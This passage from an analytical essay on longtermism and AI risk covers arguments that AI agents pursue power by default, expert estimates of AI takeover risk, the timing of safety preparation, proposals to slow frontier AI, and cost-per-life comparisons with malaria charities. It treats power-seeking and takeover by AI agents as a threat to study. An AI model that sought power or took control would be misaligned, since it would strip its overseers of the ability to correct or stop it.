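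The best reply appeared a year earlier, in answer to a 2024 version of Thorstad's paper. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) sets out to prove a more general result. He imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility. We know nothing about its goals, so we treat it as equally likely to favour any outcome. He counts a position as more powerful if it lets the agent choose from a larger set of possible gambles over outcomes. Under several precise definitions of "larger", an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful of two positions.

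Tarsney also proves that this often can't help us predict what an agent will do. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants the power to avoid a few terrible ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants the power to bring about its few favourites. When one position offers the first kind of power and another offers the second, no general ranking can predict which one an agent will choose. The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, which no such agent would rank below anything else. Power that comes close to this is nearly as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of near-total control. It would be much less useful in a world with many rival powers, where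 no one could hope for that much control.

This answers the complaint that nobody had a general argument for power-seeking. It doesn't answer the point about the old lady, as Tarsney acknowledges. He gives no reason to think that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, and he leaves open whether making those systems safe will be difficult. The disagreement is mainly about how reliably training produces good values, which neither man's mathematics can settle.

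Thorstad concludes that if AI is much less dangerous than longtermists believe, their case for making it a priority is weaker, and poverty, health and climate change look more important by comparison. How much weaker depends on how likely a catastrophe still is. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation uses a risk of 0.1%, and showing that the arguments for a catastrophe are incomplete doesn't show that its probability is lower than that. Their calculation also includes the risk that a dictator uses AI to make his rule permanent, which doesn't require the AI itself to seek power.

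## The case for acting before anyone knows when

Greaves and MacAskill's calculation places the danger from AI somewhere in the coming century. A donor could accept it and still decide to wait. If dangerous AI is fifty years away, she might give to malaria charities now and return to AI when it starts to look threatening. Longtermists needed an argument against waiting, and their usual one does not require knowing when dangerous AI will arrive.

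The argument is that we should start preparing for dangerous AI now because there is a real chance it will arrive soon, even if it is more likely to arrive late or never. Preparation takes years, because researchers have hard problems to solve and governments have laws to pass, and a clear warning may come only when too little time is left. Preparing for a danger that never arrives would also be a much smaller mistake than meeting one unprepared.

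None of these steps involves future generations, so someone who cares only about people alive today can accept the argument too, though longtermists think the potential loss is far larger.

### Where the argument comes from

The best-known version is a comparison by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. In a 2014 article in the *Independent*, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a message from a superior alien civilization announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. We would hardly tell the aliens to call when they got here, but they thought the world was treating AI in roughly that way. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell used the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would say it was too soon to worry, because the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes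 as well as when the problem arrives.

The comparison explains why preparation time matters, but it assumes the timing is known, which is what people dispute most. The aliens have announced their visit, and astronomers have calculated the asteroid's path. AI timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability, are much less certain. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that the evidence is too thin for anyone to feel sure. He thinks we can still plan, as long as we plan for a wide range of dates.

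Much of the recent support for the claim that preparation is slow comes from people inside the AI industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems able to build their own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Fortune, 2026).

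### Start now or wait: an example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives in five years, a 40% chance that it arrives in 15, and a 50% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Preparation takes ten years and costs $1 billion a year. If the AI arrives before we finish preparing, it does $1,000 billion of damage; otherwise it does none. An unmistakable warning comes three years before the AI does.

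The table shows each policy's cost in billions of dollars. The last column shows what happens if the warning comes ten years ahead instead of three (or today, if the AI is only five years away).

| What happens | Probability | Start now | Wait, 3 years' notice | Wait, 10 years' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in 5 years | 10% | 1,005 | 1,003 | 1,005 |
| AI arrives in 15 years | 40% | 10 | 1,003 | 10 |
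| No arrival this century | 50% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | 109.5 | 501.5 | 104.5 |

With three years' notice, starting now is far better than waiting, entirely because of the scenario in which AI arrives in 15 years. Waiting is slightly better with ten years' notice, because it saves an average of $5 billion that would be wasted preparing for an AI that never comes.

Waiting therefore becomes the better policy once the notice is as long as the preparation. The other inputs have to change enormously to have the same effect. With three years' notice, waiting is better only if the chance of arrival in 15 years drops from 40% to below 1%, or if preparation costs more than $50 billion a year. The price I put on the damage is far too low for a catastrophe that might kill everyone, but when notice is short, a higher one would only increase the advantage of acting early. Critics who say that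 dangerous AI is improbable or that safety research is expensive usually haven't justified waiting. They would have a stronger argument if they said that we will have plenty of warning or that preparation will be quick.

Recent forecasting gives some reason to doubt that we will see it coming. The AI Futures Project is a small group that forecasts AI progress full time. In August 2026, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making AI progress at least 1.7 times faster by November. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concluded that this had happened, based on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator that had studied progress at Anthropic. METR's range of plausible values was wide, so the true figure may be lower. Still, these forecasters were surprised by conditions three months ahead, which makes it harder to trust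 that anyone would get ten years' notice.

### Work on systems nobody has seen

The most serious objection is that early work may be useless because nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like. Ord, who supports work on AI risk, called this problem "nearsightedness" in his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then discover that AI was not the main danger, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

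If the objection is only that early work might be wasted, starting now is still clearly the better choice in this example, since even a 3% chance that the decade's work proves useful is enough to justify it. But if late work is ten times as productive because researchers can examine the actual system, the ten-year job takes one year and three years' notice is plenty. Waiting then costs half a billion dollars on average, compared with more than $9 billion for starting now.

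Ord replied that some work is worth more when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out soon. Training is useful for the rest of a career. Recruitment compounds, so an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Poor foresight is also less of a problem for money, advocates and political influence, because people can redirect them as they learn more. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He recommended putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and more into specific research in the decades after.

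This means starting now, but mostly on work other than technical research. That was sensible advice given the timelines of 2014. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Lifland and colleagues now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. If they are right, the period Ord set aside for specific research, which was to start around 2024 and last decades, will have lasted about three years.

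Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. He did this while leading alignment research at OpenAI, before today's chatbots existed, and developers later used the technique to train them. This is decent evidence that early research can be useful even when researchers can't yet see the final system, but not that such research is sufficient. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano*, the summary of a podcast interview (Patel, 2026).

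Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, makes a more radical version of the objection. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he observes that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, not because inventors stopped to think. A commenter called titotal replied that this seems inconsistent with a call for acceleration, since people find it harder to adapt when change is very quick. People also could not try again after a failure that killed everyone, although Barnett considers such a failure very unlikely.

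### Saving the money instead

A donor worried that it is too early to see the problem clearly could invest her money and spend it later. Ord took this option seriously in 2014, noting that at a real return of a few percent a year, the same money buys twice as much work after two or three decades.

However, investing the money does not make up for lost time. In the example, $10 billion invested at 3% grows to about $14 billion by the time the warning comes in year 12, but only three years then remain for a ten-year job. The extra money helps only if more people can do the work faster. Sometimes they can, but some steps have to be done in order, like building the floors of the skyscraper.

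The saver also has to account for the chance that the catastrophe comes first and makes her fund worthless. At a 3% return, a dollar saved for a year has an expected value of about $1.02 (1.03 × 0.99) if the annual chance of catastrophe is 1%, and about $0.93 (1.03 × 0.90) if it is 10%. Saving is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is decades away, but unattractive for someone who expects it within a few years, unless she thinks money will soon do much more good than it does now.

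### When the alarm keeps sounding

Starting early can waste credibility as well as money. If campaigners announce a danger year after year and nothing happens, officials may stop listening shortly before it matters. AI companies have an additional credibility problem because they profit when their products seem powerful. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's call for a conditional pause in June 2026 came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train".

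A warning about a probability is not false just because the event doesn't happen. If someone warns every year of a 10% chance of disaster, and is exactly right, there is still a 73% chance that three years will pass without one. But a minister who has seen three quiet years can't tell from them whether the 10% was well judged or invented.

A better answer is that alarms damage credibility, while most preparation does not. Researchers can study how to control AI, and civil servants can draft emergency plans, without telling the public that the end is near. But this answer doesn't cover building a movement, which requires publicity and so puts credibility most at risk. Ord considered movement building among the most valuable early work because it was less exposed to nearsightedness.

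### Ten million years of delay

Slowing AI down is another way to get more time to prepare. How much delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whether future people count morally.

In 2003, Bostrom argued that, on the total view, safety should take priority over speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay uses up only a small fraction of the time available, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion usable years is 10 million years. Since the future could last several billion, Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years.

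He did not think this held on a person-affecting view. If extinction matters only because of the people it kills, it would have taken about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That is a terrible loss, but he placed it in the same broad range as poverty and disease. He also thought that some people alive in 2003 might live enormously long lives if technology advanced quickly enough. Anyone who cares only about existing people therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone against the near certainty that, without such advances, those people will die of old age.

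Twenty-three years later Bostrom worked out that second case in detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 with it, if it lets everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it now carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

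(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This doesn't mean that a 97% risk would be acceptable, since the formula ignores the option of waiting and treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. On his assumptions, the average person has roughly a one-in-40 chance of dying during a year's wait for the benefits. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, people have an 80% chance of surviving the launch, and a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to about 82%. Reducing the risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of about six months, compared with over ten million years on the total view.

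In most versions of his model, the best delay is a few years at most, but it is much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens the delay somewhat, and so does aversion to risk. (Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.) A much better quality of life after the launch shortens the delay. The old and the sick gain from haste, which conflicts with the interests of the young and healthy, who have time to wait.

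Bostrom's most practical suggestion, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach a dangerous AI capability quickly and then hold back for months or a few years before using it fully. This is the best plan under many settings of his model, but the result depends on a burst of safety progress. He assumes that safety work advances at a moderate pace before the dangerous system exists, very quickly for some weeks or months once researchers can test it, and more slowly after that. He offers plausible reasons for the burst but no measurements.

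*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) covers only people who already exist, so it doesn't retract the 2003 result. In his preface to a forum version, Bostrom writes that he had planned to analyse the impersonal case too, but set it aside for length. He adds that anyone choosing the best timeline overall must consider important factors that he left out.

Barnett challenges the 2003 result. He argues that an asteroid that killed us might leave a dead planet, but an AI that killed us would still be there, and could build its own civilization and settle the galaxy. What he calls a catastrophe of replacement would be horrific for eight billion people, but the universe wouldn't lose 10²³ future lives. He concludes that we should compare the people AI might kill with the people it might save. He would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a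 decade's delay to cut it by one. He estimates that a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. Bostrom's daily figure gives about 620 million, but this correction wouldn't change the conclusion.

The replacement argument works only if the machines' future would be about as good as ours. Barnett may be right that it is a mistake to assume machines cannot be conscious, but a conscious AI could still fill the galaxy with things that contain very little wellbeing. The total view is also extremely sensitive to small differences in value. If an AI civilization would be just 1% less valuable than a human one, avoiding a one-percentage-point risk of replacement would still be worth a delay of about 100,000 years on Bostrom's 2003 reasoning.

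Barnett's stronger point is that delaying AI may not change which future we get. If AI will eventually control the world whatever we do, slowing it down helps the far future only if the extra time permanently improves the AI's values or our arrangements for living with it. Longtermists believe safety research could do this, but they have to show it, and the size of the future isn't evidence that it can.

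Some longtermists add that never building advanced AI would be a disaster, because humanity might remain on Earth until an asteroid or a supervolcano wiped it out. This is a reason against a permanent ban, but hardly against a delay. On the total view, a fifty-year delay matters very little if we build the technology safely in the end. Bostrom points out that even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

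### From decades to years

This began as an argument about a distant and uncertain event. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) recalls that a decade earlier people debated whether human-level AI was over a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. By February 2026, she wrote, even people who were relatively sceptical about existential risk often expected human-level AI within five or ten years. She suspects that the remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly such AI would transform the physical world.

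The estimates shortened again in the autumn. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The same month, Christiano, who had just joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The lectures followed an open letter from AI company employees in July and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought a takeover was "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed. Gibbs (2026) took her headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, from his remark that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

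A few days later, speaking for himself and not the board, Christiano told a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. He wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft, which might take six to 12 months. Otherwise a rival could steal them and race ahead just when the companies needed to be careful. He admitted that few people shared this view.

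If he is even roughly right, the original argument needs a different conclusion. The table shows that when AI arrives in five years and preparation takes ten, starting now is no better than waiting, because preparation would finish too late either way. Delaying AI's arrival by five years would prevent the entire loss. People who believe the danger is close have therefore begun to argue less about when to start preparing and more about how to gain time.

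Amodei's proposals of November 30 are an attempt to gain time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Amodei wants to slow down but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily. The company had also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more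 than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Waiting periods cause longer delays because they would apply to each new model in turn. If companies observed the 14-day wait throughout, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay it by about two months.

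*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) looks further ahead, to superintelligence, and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and the 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's, and that model had just failed to predict the pace of progress in November. But its estimate would have to be too low by a factor of three or more for a 60-day wait to delay superintelligence by even one year.

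Lifland supports waiting periods but wants to go much further. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a plan that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

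The shorter of these delays, a year or two, can often be defended without appealing to future generations, because it is well within the range that is often best for people already alive under Bostrom's model. Waiting until 2040 is harder to defend for their sake, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Supporters of waiting until 2040 think the risk is very high, and have predicted that the present race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

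## Whether fear of AI extinction needs longtermism

In 2022 several effective altruists began arguing to their own movement that the case for preventing human extinction from AI doesn't depend on longtermism. They said a high enough chance that AI will kill everyone soon is a reason to act, whatever one thinks about future generations. They also argued that opening with moral philosophy lost listeners for no benefit.

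Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, advised the movement to simplify its pitch to "Holy shit, x-risk". Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, thought two claims were enough to justify most of what effective altruists were doing: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that a pandemic has at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He argued that these claims are already strange, and that each further premise gives listeners another chance to reject the argument. He worked full time on AI safety but was sceptical of the total view, cared much less about distant generations than about people alive now, and didn't really consider himself a longtermist. He wrote that none of this made an important difference to what he should do.

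Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander put the point more bluntly in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). One prominent forecast gave a 50% chance of world-transforming AI by 2052, so he told readers under about 50 that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". He thought longtermists rarely disagree in practice with thoughtful people who look only a century ahead. A longtermist might spend more on slightly raising economic growth, which compounds over many centuries, or on slowly improving society's values, but Alexander seldom saw longtermists working on either for that reason. He also expected the simpler pitch to start better arguments, about whether AI is likely to kill us soon rather than whether anyone can predict the year 30,000.

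Alexander and Nanda are right that fear of AI extinction doesn't need longtermism. But the movement was also asking people to fund AI safety with money that could buy bednets. A high chance of death doesn't settle whether they should, because that depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

### Counting only people alive today

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion lowers a 0.1% extinction risk by a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 per life. Bednets are cheaper, at about $4,100 per life. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that should prevent 67,000 deaths, so $4,000 is still a fair round figure. On these figures, a donor who cares only about people alive today should fund bednets.

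Now suppose the risk is 10%, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it. The money saves 8 million lives at $125 each, which is about 32 times better than bednets. In general, if the risk is *r*,

cost per life = $1 billion ÷ (8 billion × 1% × *r*) = $12.50 ÷ *r*,

which equals $4,000 when *r* is about 0.3%. Above that, a donor can prefer AI safety for the sake of the living alone. Nanda's 1% clears the bar by a factor of three.

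Longtermism therefore mattered most when the risk looked small. If the risk is 0.1%, AI safety is three times worse than bednets counting only people alive today, but 4,000 times better on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives. If the risk is 10%, AI safety is better than bednets even without counting future generations. Nanda acknowledged something similar when he wrote that the arguments for longtermism may matter much more to anyone who rejects his two claims.

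All this assumes $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. The table shows the cost of saving one living person if the same sum removes less.

| Risk of extinction from AI | $1 billion removes 1% of it | $1 billion removes 0.1% of it | $1 billion removes 0.01% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 50% | $25 | $250 | $2,500 |
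| Break-even risk against bednets | 0.3% | 3% | 31% |

Nobody has measured which column is right. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) used a rough estimate from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, that another $100 million a year could cut the risk by 1%. Assuming thirty years of that spending and a 10% risk, he calculated a cost of $375 per life saved, compared with $1,000 for preventing pandemics and $4,500 for bednets. Campaigns for farm animals cost $450 for the equivalent of one human life, though that figure depends heavily on how one weighs a chicken against a person. Lifland regarded all these numbers as so rough that work on existential risk had no clear lead when counting only those alive today. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to effective altruist causes, agreed that being "merely 4-20X better" was not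 a decisive advantage. Muehlhauser thought the money would achieve substantially less than the 80,000 Hours estimate implied.

Alexander was more optimistic. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. He thought that spending $30 million on preventing the apocalypse could probably achieve a much better chance than one in a million. This threshold, equal to about 0.003 percentage points per $1 billion, is the 0.3% break-even in different units. Lifland replied that it was far from obvious that the money could beat this threshold.

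Such estimates also go out of date as more money arrives. A commenter on Lifland's post, who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours, expected at least tens of billions of dollars to go into reducing existential risk over the next few decades. The commenter guessed that extra donations would then be 10 to 100 times less effective than the first billion. That would raise Lifland's estimate from $375 per life to between $3,750 and $37,500, making AI safety anywhere from slightly better than bednets to much worse.

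A higher estimate of the risk does not always strengthen the case for spending money to reduce it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% because the technical problem looks almost impossible should also doubt that another billion dollars will solve it.

The argument from present lives also depends on when a catastrophe would happen. One in 2090 would kill far fewer of the people alive today than one in 2030, because many of them will have died by then anyway. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the argument in two ways, since they leave less time to make AI safe and mean that nearly everyone at risk has already been born.

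### What a government would pay

Governments routinely spend far more than $4,000 to save a life. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) applies the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. The test starts from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. For 2021, the Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million and gave a lower figure of about $7 million to allow for uncertainty.

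Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They judge that the programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or five in every nine, by at least 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, that would save 181,500 of 330 million Americans. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, which is more than the programme would cost.

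This programme easily passes the government's test but would fail a donor's test. On the same assumptions, it saves 5 million people worldwide at $80,000 each, twenty times the cost of saving a life with bednets. With Shulman and Thornley's own best guess of a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the cost is still $16,000 per life.

The same gap appears in the AI figures. At a risk of 0.1%, $1 billion would save 3,300 Americans at about $300,000 each, far less than the $7 million an agency would pay. Before discounting, the spending breaks even at a risk of about 0.004% for the government and 0.3% for the donor. A person can therefore believe that AI safety is a better use of donations than bednets only if future generations count, and still think governments should spend much more on it for their own citizens' sake.

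*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses an economic model to support the view that fear of AI extinction does not need longtermism. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year on AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. As a precedent, Jones cites the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

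Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use the standard longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices. If losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for even tiny reductions in risk. It might, for example, build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley also argue that this government would reduce existential risk only slightly more than one that followed the cost-benefit test, since the test already approves the most effective projects.

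"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role" leaves longtermists the job of persuading citizens to pay for things that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges for the survivors of a catastrophe. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on these refuges.

They also identify a weakness in relying on self-interest. Nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who works for one takes on a large share of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Longtermists have another reason to do the work. They may therefore be needed to bring the spending to governments' attention, even if governments can justify it without longtermism.

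### What future generations still change

People who care only about the living have a reason to make AI safer, but Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence early shows that they also have a reason to gamble on it. If they had 40 years left and success added only 20 more, rather than many centuries, they would still gain from an immediate launch at any risk below 33%. Bostrom has since said he would not argue that this standpoint is correct. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier forum post, also concludes that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

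A model's results also depend on which benefits it includes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs extinction against economic growth, finds that a benevolent planner should accept an immediate, one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%.

MacAskill worried about this gamble when he answered Alexander. He thought that if campaigners convinced people who aren't longtermists that AI is enormously important, some of them might notice how much they could gain from it, decide the risk is small and try to speed up its development. He preferred to promote the goal itself, because people who learn only a means may stick to it when it no longer serves the goal. His example was the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s, which left environmentalists hostile to a source of clean energy. He also feared that if AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own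 lives would drift away. Progress has since accelerated, so that prediction remains untested.

Counting future generations also affects how AI compares with other disasters. Shulman and Thornley quote Ord's estimates for the next century: a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. If the war killed 5 billion people and the AI catastrophe killed 8 billion, AI would account for about three times as many expected deaths. But Ord puts the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects at 0.1%, so AI is a hundred times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. A donor who counts only the living might reasonably fund work on both, depending on what her money can achieve, while a longtermist has a much stronger reason to concentrate on AI.

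Alexander accepted part of this. In the discussion of Lifland's post, he wrote that whatever longtermism he held rested on the thought that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

Some of the worst outcomes for a longtermist involve no deaths. MacAskill thinks a large share of the future's expected value is lost in cases where engineers learn to control AI and someone uses it to lock in poor values. Someone who counts only people alive today would judge such a regime by the decades those people would spend under it, and might not object if it kept them comfortable. Thorstad's model shows that a longtermist needs the risk to stay low permanently, whereas a person who fears for her own life needs it to stay low only until she dies.

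The two donors also disagree about when to stop spending on AI safety. A donor who counts only the living should return to funding bednets once an extra $1 billion reduces extinction risk by less than about 0.003 percentage points. One who counts 10¹⁴ future lives should continue until the reduction is 12,500 times smaller. Counting future generations could therefore make a large difference to the budget even when both donors agree that AI comes first.

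Finally, some people find longtermism's hopeful picture of the future more persuasive than a warning. MacAskill thought the press had mostly welcomed his 2022 book about future generations, while many people on Twitter dismissed AI risk as doomsday cultism. A commenter who often talked to newcomers found it easier to interest them in longtermism than to convince them that AI might kill them. Another commenter, a psychology professor, argued that people who already accept the danger burn out unless they have something to look forward to. But he or she warned that the future has to look familiar enough to be worth fighting for, because many religious and conservative people would see nothing worth saving in a world that belongs to machines.

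## Money, careers and government posts

In 2000, hardly anyone earned a living working on the dangers of AI. By 2025, one donor was giving several hundred million dollars a year to the field. It had helped fund the training or salaries of people who had worked in AI companies, think tanks, Congress and federal agencies. Small research institutes came first, then the donor, then programmes that steered graduates into the field, and finally jobs close to people in power.

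### The first institutes

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute were among the first organisations to study the danger. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, credit the two institutes with most of the influential early articles, although only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Researchers and officials still use their terms "alignment", which means getting an AI system to act on human values, and "corrigibility", which means that people can correct the system or switch it off.

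MIRI depended on a few private donors, chiefly the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind, and Thiel became its first investor. DeepMind was the first company to declare that it would build AI as capable as people at every mental task. MIRI had switched in 2005 from trying to speed up the development of such AI to guarding against its risks, so one of the network's first practical effects was to help fund a technology its members had begun to fear.

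### A donor changes its mind

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave much larger sums through Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky ran. Karnofsky, who had worked at a hedge fund before co-founding GiveWell, at first turned MIRI down.

Karnofsky explained why in 2011. He agreed with many of MIRI's most controversial views, including the claim that a badly designed AI was an existential risk. But he knew little about AI research, and few of the people who should have known more had endorsed MIRI. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, describe how Open Philanthropy reversed this judgement in 2015. Its staff carried out a "shallow investigation", which consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already warned of the danger. Karnofsky had also read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*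 and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded. He now believed that no academic field was studying the danger, so there were no established experts to defer to, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

Effective altruists usually rank causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much extra work would help). Open Philanthropy rated AI extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. Taillandier and colleagues argue that these ratings relied heavily on intuition. Open Philanthropy's staff thought neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs.

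Longtermism affected how causes were rated for importance. A fellow of Bostrom's institute told Taillandier and colleagues that the movement had begun with fairly crisp measures of what it costs to save a life. Malaria and deworming charities then rated lower once astronomical numbers of future people were included. He hoped this was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

Karnofsky had already accepted in 2011 that the stakes were enormous, but he still declined to pay. What changed by 2015 was his opinion of who understood the problem. Belief in the size of the future may have been necessary for the decision, but it wasn't enough.

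In 2015, Open Philanthropy made one of its early grants, $1,186,000 for research proposals that the Future of Life Institute had collected (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that year. Open Philanthropy started a full AI programme in 2016, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

People in the movement still argue about the OpenAI grant. Critics say it helped the company succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. Defenders reply that the grant hardly affected the pace of AI, because OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that it may have gained Open Philanthropy some say over safety. Campos and Schiff use the dispute to show how hard it is to judge what difference this kind of giving makes, since other teams might have produced the same results without the grant. Donors to environmental causes can at least measure water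 quality or emissions, but donors who want to prevent extinction have no such measure and won't know whether they helped even if humanity survives.

### Counting the money

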